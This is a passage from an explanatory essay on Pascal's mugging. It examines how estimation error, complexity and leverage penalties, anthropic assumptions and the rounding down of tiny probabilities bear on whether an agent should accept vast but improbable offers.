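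A misleading model can cause worse problems. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model is accurate on past data but ranks highest an option for which data are sparse. None of the predicted benefit is real, and testing the model on separate data does not reveal this. The mugger's offer is also far outside anything Pascal has experienced.

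For Pascal the choice of prior settles the decision. If the prior has a standard deviation of t days instead of one, the adjusted value is

X × t²/(t² + s²).

With an estimate of 100 days and an error of 100 days, the offer is worth 0.01 days if t is 1, about 0.99 days if t is 10, and 50 days if t is 100. Pascal should keep his wallet if t is below about ten days and hand it over if t is higher, but he couldn't work out which is the case from any record of past cases.

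He could average over the possibilities, as he did with the possible chances. Suppose he starts by considering standard deviations of 1 day and 100 days equally likely. The estimate of 100 days fits both about equally well, so it barely changes their probabilities, and the offer is worth about 24 days. Uncertainty about the prior therefore makes him more inclined to pay.

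## Working with errors of several orders of magnitude

Pascal's errors about the mugger's honesty are multiplicative, so a bell curve fits them better in log odds than in days. A log scale also suits very small probabilities because people tend to reach them by multiplying several larger ones. Multiplying numbers adds their logarithms, and the sum of many independent quantities roughly follows a bell curve. *Some Properties of Joint Probability Distributions* (2013) tested this on the probabilities of combinations of events and found a close fit with as few as ten events. The probabilities are then log-normal, with most very small and a few far larger than the rest.

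### Why symmetric errors are not neutral

The average of the probabilities 10⁻¹⁶, 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻¹⁴ is 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁵. This is higher than the middle value because 10⁻¹⁴ is 9 × 10⁻¹⁵ above it, while 10⁻¹⁶ is below it by only a tenth as much.

The ordinary average is the right one for calculating expected value. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a player enters a lottery with a 1 in 100 chance of winning or one with a 1 in 10,000 chance. In 20,000 plays, the player enters each lottery about 10,000 times and wins about 100 times in the first and once in the second, or about once in 198 plays overall. The midpoint on a log scale, 1 in 1,000, would be too low by a factor of about five.

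Errors of a factor of ten in either direction can make Pascal's estimates too high or too low. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ for every mugger, and Pascal estimates 10⁻¹⁶, 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻¹⁴ equally often. His estimates average 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is 3.7 times too high. Now suppose he estimates 10⁻¹⁵, but his evidence is equally likely to support any of the three figures. He should use their mean, 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁵, so his estimate is 3.7 times too low. Noise in the estimates makes them too high on average, while uncertainty about the right figure raises its mean above its median, the value it is equally likely to fall above or below.

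Both effects grow very quickly with the size of the error. If the logarithm of a quantity follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of s orders of magnitude, then

mean = median × 10^(1.15 s²),

where 1.15 is half the natural logarithm of 10. The mean is about twice the median when s is 0.5, 14 times when s is 1, and 40,000 times when s is 2.

### Confusing the median with the mean

Engineers face this gap when they estimate failure rates. In *Uncertainty Estimation Cheat Sheet for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Britton, Al Hassan and Ring consider a component with a reported rate of 50 failures per million hours. They assume a log-normal distribution whose 95th percentile is nine times its median. The mean is 122 if 50 is the median, and 727 if 50 is the most likely value. If 50 is the mean, the median is only about 20. In their example of a choice between two spacecraft designs, which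 design was safer depended on whether the analysts took the reported figures to be means, medians or most likely values.

Lewis (1985) found a similar mistake in nuclear safety. Analysts usually reported the median probability of each kind of accident, then added the medians to get the total risk. Suppose a reactor can melt down in ten ways, each with a median probability of one in a million per year and a typical error of one order of magnitude. The medians add up to 1 in 100,000, but the expected total is about 1 in 7,000.

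In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) applied random sampling to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy by multiplying seven factors. They drew a value for each factor at random from published estimates, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times. The results had a median of 100 and a mean of 53 million, yet about 30 percent were below one. The expected number of civilisations can therefore be large even when there is a good chance that we are alone.

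However, uncertainty does not always raise the mean. In another of their examples, nine independent factors each lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Multiplying the nine midpoints gives one in a billion. Including the uncertainty leaves the mean of the product at that value but lowers the median to about one in 11 billion.

Pascal therefore needs to know what his 10⁻¹⁶ stands for. If it is his credence after considering everything, it is already a mean and he should not adjust it. If it is the middle of a range of guesses, his credence should be higher than 10⁻¹⁶.

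### Muggers who look alike

Russell uses two models to work out how Pascal should account for his own mistakes. Pascal expects to meet another mugger tomorrow and wants to decide now which offers to accept. In the simpler model, the appearance of half of all muggers supports a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ that they are honest, while the appearance of the other half supports only 10⁻²⁰. Pascal cannot tell them apart, so he is equally likely to guess either figure whoever he meets. Whatever he guesses, the probability that the mugger is honest is the average of the two, or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷.

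Each mugger asks for Pascal's probability estimate, then promises enough happy days to make the offer look worth 1.5 days, when the wallet is worth one. If Pascal says 10⁻¹⁶, the mugger promises 1.5 × 10¹⁶ days. At the average probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷, that offer is worth about 0.75 days, so Pascal should plan to refuse it. If he says 10⁻²⁰, the mugger promises 1.5 × 10²⁰ days, and the same average probability makes the offer worth about 7,500 days. Pascal should therefore plan to accept offers only from the muggers who seem least honest.

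The result is less strange than it sounds, because a surprisingly low estimate is more likely to be too low than too high, and the mugger has raised his promise to make up for Pascal's baseless doubts. The model also assumes that a mugger who promises more is no less likely to be honest.

Planning ahead gives Pascal little protection. His higher estimate is too high by a factor of two, so under the plan he rejects only offers that look worth less than two days. An offer that looks worth 100 days, like the one that cost him his wallet, is still worth 50 after correcting for this error. He could justify refusing it only if he tended to overestimate honesty by a factor of more than 100.

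Pascal objects to the model because, if he knows that his impressions of muggers are worthless, he should not base an estimate on them. Philosophers call evidence about the reliability of one's own reasoning higher-order evidence, and Pascal proposes a rule for using it. If he estimates the probability that the mugger is honest at p, and the probability given that estimate is q, he should believe q. Under this rule, his probability in the model would stay at 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ whatever the mugger looked like, and he would not need a plan to protect him from his later judgement.

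Arnauld replies that this abandons the principle that Pascal should update on all his evidence. Pascal has seen the mugger's face, which is evidence about the man's honesty even if Pascal reads it badly. Pascal could also misapply the new rule. The rule is easy to follow when it tells him not to change his mind at all, but he has some ability to judge strangers, so he should change his mind somewhat and may misjudge by how much.

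Arnauld is right that Pascal can't avoid error by adopting a rule about error. But whether Pascal corrects his estimate in advance or on the spot, he replaces one positive probability with another, so their disagreement makes little difference to whether he should ignore the offer.

### Errors in log odds

Russell's other model gives Pascal some skill. The evidence supports different log odds of honesty for different muggers, normally distributed with a mean of −16 and a standard deviation of 2. About 95 percent of muggers therefore have a probability of honesty between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹². Pascal's estimate of the log odds, x, is correct on average but has an entirely computational error with a standard deviation of 3.

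His posterior takes three steps to calculate:

1. Weight the prior mean and the estimate by one over their variances, which are 4 and 9, as in Karnofsky's model. The median log odds become (9 × (−16) + 4x)/13.
2. Find the variance that remains, which is 1/(1/4 + 1/9) = 36/13, or about 2.77.
3. Convert the median into a mean by adding 1.15 × 2.77, or about 3.19 orders of magnitude.

If Pascal's estimate is 10⁻¹², the median is −14.77 in log odds, or a probability of 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁵, and the mean is −11.58, or 2.6 × 10⁻¹². Expected value depends on the mean, so he should act on a probability slightly higher than his estimate.

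| Pascal's estimate | Posterior median | Posterior mean | Correction to the estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 5.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 9.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ | Raise it 900,000 times |
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ | Raise it 1,500 times |
| 10⁻¹² | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 2.6 × 10⁻¹² | Raise it 2.6 times |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | Lower it 9 times |

Russell's preprint gives a reduction by a factor of 225 for an estimate of 10⁻¹² and 5,000 for an estimate of 10⁻¹⁰, but these figures do not match its stated parameters. The difference affects Arnauld's advice. He tells Pascal to refuse a mugger whose offer looks worth 100 days at an estimate of 10⁻¹², but with the stated parameters the offer is worth about 260 days.

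Pascal should raise any estimate below the prior mean, about 4 × 10⁻¹², and lower any estimate above it. About nine in ten of his estimates will fall below the prior mean. Estimates like these are still too high on average, because a few enormous overestimates pull up the average.

Raising low estimates also makes sense in more ordinary settings. *Irrational Exuberance* (James, Radchenko and Rava, 2019) describes an investor who buys only bonds with an estimated default risk of 1 in 1,000. In the paper's simulation, the estimates were correct on average for any given true risk, yet about 4 in 1,000 of her bonds would default, because choosing the lowest estimates meant choosing many that were too low. The simulation assumed true risks spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the size of the correction does not carry over to Pascal's mugging.

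James and colleagues also recommend raising low estimates above the average true risk. They measure error as a proportion of the estimate, which very heavily penalises reporting a 1 in 100 risk as 1 in 10,000. That may suit a patient deciding whether to have surgery, for whom missing a danger is worse than a false alarm. An agent calculating expected value should raise low estimates only as far as the average true risk.

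### What computation changes in this model

More computation can shrink Pascal's error. The next table assumes that he arrives at the same estimate, 10⁻¹², with different amounts of error.

| Standard deviation of the error, in orders of magnitude | Posterior median | Posterior mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 2.6 × 10⁻¹² |
| 1 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹² |
| 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻¹² | 1.0 × 10⁻¹² |

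Removing all the error raises the median by a factor of almost 600 but lowers the mean by a factor of only 2.6, so an agent with unlimited computation would value the offer at a little under 40 percent of what the noisy agent does. Increasing the error doesn't justify refusing the offer either. As the error grows without limit, the estimate becomes uninformative and the mean returns to the prior mean of 4 × 10⁻¹². In this model, noise is no reason to treat the probability as zero.

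A real agent who keeps thinking will usually arrive at a different estimate. If Pascal starts with an estimate of 10⁻¹² and an error of three orders of magnitude, there is an even chance that the right figure is below 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ and only about a 5 percent chance that it is above 10⁻¹². Suppose the mugger promises 10¹⁴ days, so that the offer looks worth 100 days. There is a 68 percent chance that perfect reasoning would show it to be worth less than Pascal's wallet, which is worth one day. The average is still about 260 days, because in some of the remaining cases the offer is worth vastly more. Finding out before he decides would gain Pascal about 0.6 days, since accepting can lose him at most the wallet.

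The model's weak point is its reliance on extreme possibilities. Half of the mean of 2.6 × 10⁻¹² comes from cases in which the evidence really supports a probability above 4 in a billion, and Pascal thinks there is only about a 1 in 16,000 chance of that. Nobody could check whether a bell curve is accurate so far from its centre. If Pascal is sure that no mugger's appearance could support a probability above 10⁻¹², which excludes only about the top 2 percent of the prior, the mean drops to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴.

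Noise would then be a reason to cut an estimate of 10⁻¹² by a factor of about 24, and removing the noise would make the offer more attractive. Whether the correction raises or lowers the estimate therefore depends on the far end of the prior. But an offer that looked worth 100 days would still be worth about four, and the mugger could offset the cut by promising 24 times as much. Arnauld reaches the same conclusion without these figures. Allowing for mistakes changes how large a prize has to be to justify accepting the offer, but for any finite correction, some prize is large enough.

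### Uncertainty about the stakes

Most people who face a remote possibility are not dealing with a mugger who adjusts his promises to his victim. Arnauld imagines twenty-first-century benefactors who can either buy nets that protect children from fever or fund a speculative machine that might help far more people. They would have to estimate both the machine's chance of success and how much good it would do.

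In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) argues that uncertainty spanning many orders of magnitude tends to push the estimated stakes up. Suppose the true number of future people is equally likely to be ten times someone's best estimate or a tenth of it. The average of those two possibilities is about five times the original estimate. The effect grows as the range widens, provided that the uncertainty stays roughly symmetric on a log scale.

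That condition matters because new considerations can also move the middle of the range. If 10 billion people live in each century for the next billion years, there will be 10¹⁷ future lives, and preventing human extinction this century might appear to save all of them. Tarsney acknowledges the objection that such figures come from overly simple models, which treat one event in this century as having the same effect on millions of later centuries.

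In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that correcting three mistakes in such models substantially lowers the value of preventing extinction. One is ignoring background risk, the danger from everything else that might end humanity. If humanity survives this century but faces a 1 percent risk of extinction in every later one, it can expect to last about another 100 centuries. At 10 billion lives per century, that is 10¹² lives, or 100,000 times fewer than the simple model gives. The other two mistakes are confusing a reduction in risk over one period with a reduction over the whole future, and neglecting how population size changes.

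Tarsney replies that the simple model needs only a small chance of being right. Perhaps humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous time, after which settlements on other planets and greater wisdom will make extinction very unlikely. Tarsney thinks it would be overconfident to give this hypothesis a probability below 0.1 percent. If the hypothesis implies the full 10¹⁷ lives, even a 0.1 percent probability adds 10¹⁴ lives to the expected total, a hundred times as many as the constant-risk model gives.

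The reply works only if the hypothesis deserves a credence of about that size. At one in a million it would contribute 10¹¹ lives, a tenth of what the constant-risk model gives, and Thorstad's correction would still be almost entirely correct. A claim that a hypothesis deserves some minimum credence needs evidence for that hypothesis, not just doubt about its rivals. The possibility of settling other planets is some evidence here, because settlement is one way the risk might fall, whereas the mugger has offered Pascal no comparable evidence.

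## Penalising claims of large influence

The mugger can promise enough to outweigh any fixed correction for error, so Pascal needs a credence that falls at least as fast as the promise grows. Two rules for setting priors might give him one. The first gives lower priors to more complicated claims, and the second gives lower priors to claims that imply one person can affect a great many others.

### Why a complexity penalty is not enough

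A complexity penalty halves a hypothesis's prior probability for every bit in the shortest computer program that yields the hypothesis's predictions. It formalises Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations.

The penalty easily justifies refusing Bostrom's mugger. A full account of the mugger's magic surely takes at least 60 bits, which reduces the value of the promise by a factor of at least 2⁶⁰. Since 2⁶⁰ is slightly more than 10¹⁸, a promise of 10¹⁸ happy days is worth less than one day. *Pascal's Muggle* gives the same answer to a promise of a googol lives (10¹⁰⁰), where the account would need more than 332 bits.

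However, a vast number can have a short description. The mugger in Yudkowsky's original 2007 post uses up-arrow notation, in which each extra arrow means repeating the previous operation. So 3↑3 is 3³, or 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes high. Suppose each extra arrow adds ten bits to the description. Going from two arrows to three then divides the prior by 1,024 but multiplies the payoff by a number with far more digits than there are atoms in the visible universe.

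This is a problem even if Pascal never meets a mugger. To find the expected value of any action, he has to add up the contributions of all the hypotheses about what it might do. If payoffs grow faster than priors shrink, the contributions keep growing and the sum never converges. Ordinary prediction doesn't have this problem because no hypothesis can give an event a probability above 1, so the contributions of more complicated hypotheses shrink with their priors.

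Paying the mugger might also cause him to kill the same number of people, but Yudkowsky argues that this would remove the reason to pay only if the two possibilities cancelled exactly. The mugger's statement that he will save people is at least slightly more likely if he intends to save them than if he intends to kill them. With a googolplex lives at stake (10 to the power of a googol), a difference in probability of one part in a googol would still outweigh everything else Pascal cares about.

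De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved a general result of this kind. The agent considers every computable hypothesis that fits its observations, and gives each one a probability above some positive floor that a computer could calculate. The proof has four steps:

1. List all computer programs in order, and let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs.
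2. Show that B(n) exceeds any function a computer can calculate, for infinitely many values of n.
3. For each n, construct a hypothesis that fits the observations and has a payoff of at least B(n).
4. Since B(n) exceeds one divided by the floor infinitely often, infinitely many hypotheses contribute at least 1 to the expected value, in absolute terms. A sum like that cannot converge.

An agent with a computable measure of value therefore has well-defined expected values only if that measure is bounded, meaning that there is a limit to how good or bad an outcome can be. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to agents that act repeatedly. The 2009 paper lists some ways to avoid the problem, such as considering fewer hypotheses, and suggests that a bounded measure may be the simplest. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that an immortal agent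 who reached the bound would have no reason to do anything more. A leverage penalty leaves values unbounded and changes the prior instead.

### Few people can decide the fate of many

An airliner with 200 people on board has two pilots, so a person chosen at random has a 1 in 100 chance of being a pilot. The economist Robin Hanson suggested in a comment on the original post that Pascal should think about the mugger in a similar way. If a huge number of people exist, hardly any of them can decide what happens to all the others.

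*Pascal's Muggle* makes this more precise by allowing for shared responsibility. It assumes that at most ten people can be jointly responsible for an event, and that at most ten such events settle a person's fate. No more than 100 people can then be responsible for any one person's fate. Suppose a world has T people, and m of them each decide the fates of N others. Counting every pair of a decider and an affected person gives

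m × N ≤ 100 × T,

and therefore

m/T ≤ 100/N.

A randomly chosen person has at most a 100/N chance of being a decider, however many people there are in total. The constant depends on how strictly we define responsibility, so people usually say the chance is of order 1/N. If Pascal takes this as his prior, the mugger gains nothing by promising more, because the prior falls in proportion to the promise.

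The leverage penalty needs a complexity penalty alongside it. With a prior of exactly 1/N, a promise to save N people for five dollars is worth one expected life, which is well worth five dollars. N can also take infinitely many values, and if each contributes one expected life, the total is infinite. If a hypothesis takes K bits to describe, the two penalties together give it a prior of at most about 2⁻ᴷ/N. It then contributes at most about 2⁻ᴷ expected lives, and contributions of that size have a finite sum. The sum converges although the payoffs are unbounded, so the priors cannot have the kind of floor that de Blanc's theorem assumes, and the result does not contradict the theorem.

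*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* argues that the penalty should be exactly proportional to the payoff. If it were steeper, an agent might refuse to pay $20 for one large promise but agree to pay a penny each for 2,000 small ones that add up to the same total. But a proportional penalty has the same problem. If a promise to save N lives is given a probability of 1/N, the large promise offers one expected life for $20, while each small one offers one expected life for a penny. The mistake in both cases is to treat the small promises separately. A man who is lying about the first is almost certainly lying about the rest, so the agent should judge all 2,000 as a single large promise.

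### 226 bits

A leverage penalty could seem to forbid anyone from believing that they are important. Yudkowsky tests this on humanity. The part of the universe that people might one day reach contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, and he uses the same number as a very loose estimate of how many century-long lives it could support. About 10¹¹ humans have lived so far. If they are jointly responsible for that whole future, and up to ten such groups could share the responsibility, the prior for being one of them is

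10 × 10¹¹ / 10⁸⁰ = 10⁻⁶⁸.

Since 10⁶⁸ is about 2²²⁶, it takes 226 bits of evidence to reach even odds. Yudkowsky estimates that the eyes supply around a million bits of information per second. Not all of that is evidence about where one is, but only a tiny fraction needs to be. If only early humans have experiences like reading a newspaper on Earth, a glance around the room provides enough evidence.

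The same reasoning applies to someone who wonders whether they are one of the perhaps 10,000 people who will do the most to secure that future. Only one early human in 10 million is in that group, so concluding that they belong to it takes about 23 more bits of evidence. Most of the improbability lies in being an early human. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that a leverage penalty would make it absurdly unlikely that people today can do anything about global warming, which may affect trillions of people. But 40 bits of evidence are enough to overcome a prior of one in a trillion, and thermometers and climate records can provide far more.

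### Pascal's Muggle

If N is a googolplex, however, Pascal would need about 3.3 googol bits of evidence, which he cannot get. A century of sight at a million bits per second would give him about 3 × 10¹⁵ bits. Even if every bit were reliable to one part in a trillion, the evidence could favour the mugger by at most about 4 × 10¹⁶ orders of magnitude, and Pascal needs 10¹⁰⁰. Long before the evidence got that strong, hallucination would become the more likely explanation for it.

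Yudkowsky calls someone in this position a Pascal's Muggle, after the non-magical people in the Harry Potter books. The mugger opens a fiery portal in the sky and offers to rearrange the planets. The Muggle accepts his extraordinary powers, but remains certain that the mugger will not save a googolplex people. A few days later, a physicist shows the Muggle simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. The equations also imply that humanity's descendants could create a googolplex people, so the Muggle rejects the equations. A prior that no possible experience could overcome seems wrong, because it works almost exactly like a probability of zero.

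### Value that tracks the evidence

The Muggle is wrong to refuse the mugger, even by the standards of the leverage penalty. Suppose the prior odds are 1 to N and the evidence is L times as likely if the mugger is honest as it is if he isn't. The posterior odds are L to N. When N is much larger than L, the probability is about L/N and the expected number of lives saved is

N × L/N = L.

The torn sky might be a billion times as likely if the mugger is genuine as if he is not. The table shows what his offer is worth given that evidence, leaving out the complexity penalty.

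| Lives promised, N | Probability after the evidence | Expected lives saved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 99.9 percent | 999,000 |
| 1 trillion | 0.1 percent | About 1 billion |
| 10⁸⁰ | 10⁻⁷¹ | 1 billion |
| A googolplex | 1 billion divided by a googolplex | 1 billion |

Once the promised benefit is large enough, the value of the offer depends only on the evidence. In a revised dialogue in *Pascal's Muggle*, the victim still thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying, but hands over five dollars. Yudkowsky finds this more sensible than refusing, though he is uneasy about someone paying for a benefit they consider so improbable.

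Given this result, it matters how much evidence a stranger's bare promise provides. A fraud has a reason to make one, since it might earn him five dollars, while someone who can create universes has little need for the money. The promise may therefore be no evidence at all. Tearing open the sky is much better evidence, because no ordinary fraud could do it for less money than he hopes to gain.

Some people would refuse the bare promise because paying encourages more muggers. That is sensible with ordinary sums, but it cannot replace the leverage penalty, because the harm from extra muggers is limited. Without the penalty, even a tiny probability of saving a googolplex people outweighs that harm.

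### What the penalty means for estimation error

The argument in this subsection is original analysis. A leverage penalty is part of the prior, so unlike shrinkage, it does not depend on how noisy an estimate is. An agent who had reasoned perfectly would have no noise to correct through shrinkage but would still apply the penalty. Cheaper computation therefore weakens the effort-based ground but not the penalty.

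The penalty also limits the damage that errors can do. If Pascal's credence is too high or too low by a factor of k, his estimate of the offer's value is wrong by the same factor, but with the penalty that value does not depend on N. If the offer looks worth a millionth of a life and his credence is a thousand times too low, the offer is really worth a thousandth of a life, and the mugger cannot raise that value by promising more.

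But the penalty does not support discounting small probabilities to zero. The mugger's offer still has a small positive value, which rises in proportion to the evidence. If Pascal's estimate of that evidence is poor, he has reason to improve it or average over the possibilities, as with any other estimate. The penalty allows him to refuse a bare promise without appealing to estimation error.

Even a small doubt about the penalty can undo it. Suppose Pascal is 99.9999 percent sure that his prior should include the penalty, and that without it his credence in the mugger's promise would be 10⁻¹⁶, however large the promise. Averaging over the two priors gives him a credence of at least 10⁻²², so a promise of 10³⁰ lives is worth at least 100 million lives in expectation.

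The limit on m/T is simple arithmetic, so any doubt about it is a computational error that more thought would remove, as a defender could reply. But Pascal also has to assume that he should reason as if he were a randomly chosen person, which arithmetic does not prove.

### Suspecting a mistake in the prior

The torn sky makes Yudkowsky's character doubt his original prior instead of updating it in the ordinary way. This is the only place where Yudkowsky appeals to limited computation, and he illustrates it with mathematics. Suppose a mathematician gives an unproved statement, X, a probability of 50 percent. A colleague then shows her a statement, Y, that very probably follows from her axioms and clearly implies X. She now thinks there is a 90 percent chance that X and Y are both true. That is inconsistent with giving X only 50 percent, so she raises her probability for X, although all she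 has learned is more about what her axioms imply.

Something similar happens when strong evidence supports a claim that seemed almost impossible. Suppose Pascal writes down a claim with a prior of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, then sees evidence that favours it by a factor of 10¹⁰. An ordinary update would raise his probability to 10⁻⁹⁰. But evidence that strong turns up in favour of a false claim at most once in 10 billion times. Yudkowsky remarks that someone with well-calibrated priors should not expect to face this situation before they are 10 billion days old. It is far more likely that Pascal's prior was wrong or that the evidence is weaker than it looks.

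The mugger has a good reply. Suppose Pascal expects that a torn sky would raise his credence to 1 in 1,000, and thinks that there is a one in a trillion chance of seeing one. The rules of probability then require his credence today to be at least

10⁻¹² × 10⁻³ = 10⁻¹⁵,

which is easily high enough for a promise of a googolplex lives to succeed. Yudkowsky's character admits that he is being inconsistent, and says that an agent without infinite computing power may have to be. He would revise his prior only if he really saw the evidence.

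This defence is not convincing. The mathematician had to change her mind as soon as she thought of Y, without observing anything. Pascal has already imagined the torn sky and worked out how he would respond, so a lack of computing power no longer excuses him from applying the result. If the torn sky would persuade him, his credence today is not as low as the leverage penalty requires.

An agent with more computation would make fewer errors, but it might never know when it had corrected them all. In *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, Hutter (2005) notes that the standard complexity-based prior is enumerable but not estimable, meaning that a program can approach the correct value from below but cannot guarantee how close it has come. The agent could always find a shorter description of the mugger's powers, and one that was 100 bits shorter would multiply the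 prior probability that he has them by about 10³⁰.

That is a huge revision, but it is tiny compared with a googolplex. The factor of 1/N comes from counting people, so finding a shorter description does not change it. An agent with unlimited computation that accepted the leverage penalty would therefore not find that it had miscalculated when the sky tore open. It would pay the mugger in proportion to the evidence and still believe he was almost certainly lying about the googolplex. Anyone who thinks that belief is wrong has to reject the penalty, because more computation will not correct the belief.

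### Pigs, paperclips and bystanders

Hanson's argument depends on the number of people affected, so it doesn't cover a mugger who promises something else. In a comment on the original post, one reader imagined a mugger who threatens to create a vast factory farm full of pigs. If Pascal could not have been one of the pigs, their number does not make his position more surprising. The same applies to paperclips promised to an agent that values them. In Bostrom's version, the mugger offers all the happy days to Pascal himself, so counting the people affected gives no penalty.

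Yudkowsky's later version counts points in a network of causes and effects instead of people. In a finite network, very few points can each have a unique influence on N others. We can count days in a similar way. Pascal makes his decision on none of the 10¹⁸ days that Bostrom's mugger offers, so a day chosen at random from his life would almost never be the day he decides.

The arithmetic still works, but it is harder to see why it should determine what Pascal believes. He can perhaps imagine having been someone else, but it is unclear what it would mean for him to have been a paperclip. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions*, a set of working notes, raises the same problem. A penalty based on random sampling seems to require that only agents matter morally, since otherwise a hypothesis can include any number of non-agents who matter.

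Bystanders are less of a problem. Someone who overhears the mugger should doubt him almost as much as Pascal does, even though she has no decision to make. If the mugger is telling the truth, hardly anyone in the universe is standing next to a person with that much influence. With ten people in earshot, the chance of being one of them is about 10/N, so her prior is almost as low as Pascal's. The penalty measures how unusual it is to be in a particular place, and she is in the same place as Pascal.

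### Distrusting theories that imply a large future

Yudkowsky's 226 bits of evidence show that someone is an early human rather than one of the many people who come later. They do not show that there will be any later people, because early humans would have the same experiences whether the future turned out vast or empty.

Suppose two theories are initially equally plausible, but one implies 10¹² humans in total and the other 10²⁰. A randomly chosen human has a 1 in 10 chance of being among the first 10¹¹ on the first theory, but only a one in a billion chance on the second. Learning that one is among them therefore favours the first theory by a factor of 100 million. This is the doomsday argument, and a commenter on the original post pointed out that the leverage penalty seemed to require accepting it. The same reasoning leads the Muggle to reject the physicist's equations.

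Whether to accept it depends on how people should reason about their own existence. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* defines the two main rules. The self-sampling assumption is that people should reason as if randomly selected from a reference class, such as all humans. The self-indication assumption is that a person's existence is evidence for a universe with many people, since such a universe is more likely to contain any particular person. In the example, the self-indication assumption favours the larger future by a factor of 100 million, which exactly cancels the effect of being early. The paper argues that any other rule leads to the doomsday argument and to even stranger conclusions.

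The leverage penalty comes from the self-sampling assumption. Anyone who uses it against the mugger must also be suspicious of well-supported theories that predict a large future. Adopting the self-indication assumption instead would let them accept those theories, but they would lose the simple reason for giving the mugger a prior of 1/N.

*How the simulation argument dampens future fanaticism* (Tomasik 2016) reaches a similar conclusion without a penalty on influence. There is a non-trivial chance that most copies of us live in short simulations that advanced civilisations run of their own past. Actions that seem to shape the distant future would then usually fail to do so, but every copy who helped people in the short run would still have helped them. If each original had 10²⁰ simulated copies, a person's expected influence on the distant future would fall by about that factor. Unlike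 a leverage penalty, this reduction depends on a claim about the world, and evidence about simulations could change it.

### Choosing for every copy at once

Alex Mennen gives another argument against the penalty in *more on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior*. Suppose there are N copies of Pascal. A genuine mugger approaches one of them and will kill the rest unless that copy pays five dollars. Pascal can choose a single policy for all the copies instead of asking which one he is. The policy applies to whichever copy the mugger approaches, so the low probability of being that copy no longer matters. A policy of paying saves about *a* × N lives on average, where *a* is the probability that the story is true.

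Other people replied that Pascal must also consider worlds with N copies and no genuine muggers. Suppose such worlds have probability b, and one copy in 10 billion meets a fraud. The policy then costs an average of b × N × 10⁻¹⁰ × 5 dollars. N appears in both the benefit and the cost, so it cancels. If a life is worth $5 million, Pascal should refuse whenever b is more than 10¹⁶ times a. This has much the same effect as a leverage penalty, since promising more does not help the mugger.

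Mennen answers that there might instead be N² copies, of whom N meet genuine muggers who each control the fates of N others, which favours paying. But there might also be N² copies who meet only frauds, which favours refusing, or N³ copies, of whom N² meet genuine muggers, and so on. Whether Pascal should pay depends on where he stops considering further possibilities, much as 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … seems to equal 0 or 1 depending on how the terms are grouped. The leverage penalty gives no reason to think that the expected number of people is finite, and if it is infinite, the expected values still do not converge.

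Mennen concludes that value does not increase in proportion to the number of people. A defender of the penalty could instead adopt a prior that makes very large populations so improbable that the expected population is finite. But that prior would have to give large universes a low probability even if nobody in them had unusual influence, and Hanson's argument gives no reason for doing so.

Another solution is to give each person a weight, with the weights adding up to a finite total. In the comments on the original post, Wei Dai proposed giving less weight to people who take more information to locate in the universe. Yudkowsky asked whether his life would become more valuable if he put a giant arrow in orbit pointing at himself. Dai accepted that it would, but added that the arrow would raise the value of everyone near Yudkowsky by almost as much. Bostrom asked about a universe with two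 very similar people. Each might have a 50% chance of being either person, but each person's welfare should surely count in full.

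## When unreliability permits ignoring a possibility

Pascal can still defend premise 3 directly, by arguing that a bad enough estimate permits him to ignore a possibility. Neither shrinkage nor Russell's models of noisy estimates establish this, because both replace one positive probability with another. Several philosophers argue that when the evidence is poor enough, the agent has no single probability to act on.

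### Three defences of rounding down

In the Rethink Priorities essay on rounding down, Hayley Clatterbuck distinguishes two versions of the practice. One ignores small probabilities even when the agent knows them exactly, as in a lottery, while the other ignores them only when the agent is unsure of them. Estimation error matters only to the second version, which Clatterbuck defends by drawing on the philosophers Bradley Monton and Nicholas Smith.

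Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), argues that very small probabilities are often amorphous. Suppose a mugger promises a billion dollars, and his victim thinks there is a one in a billion chance that he will pay. If the victim keeps his money, a second mugger might offer two billion. The victim should wait for the second mugger if the chance of meeting one is above 1 in 2 billion, and otherwise give his money to the first. Nobody can judge that chance so precisely, and there are countless other remote possibilities to consider. Monton concludes that because people aren't cognitively capable of considering them all, they should ignore them all.

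Monton's defence, like the effort-based ground, gets weaker as thinking takes less effort, because an agent who could weigh a thousand times as many possibilities would have less reason to ignore them.

Monton also argues that people should avoid making life-changing decisions that a tiny adjustment to the probabilities would reverse. This advice applies equally to large probabilities. Suppose an operation is worth having only if its chance of success is above 60 percent, and the surgeon estimates 61 percent. A tiny adjustment would reverse the decision. The patient may want a second opinion, but has no reason to treat the chance of success as zero.

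Nicholas Smith (2014) starts from the tolerances in practical rules. If a plan calls for a board 10.5 cm wide, a builder can accept one that is 2 mm too wide or too narrow, because it will do the job just as well. Smith argues that decision theory also guides a practical activity, so for any gamble there must be some probability so small that a rational agent need not consider outcomes less likely than that. This argument does not depend on computation, since a builder with a perfect ruler could still accept the board.

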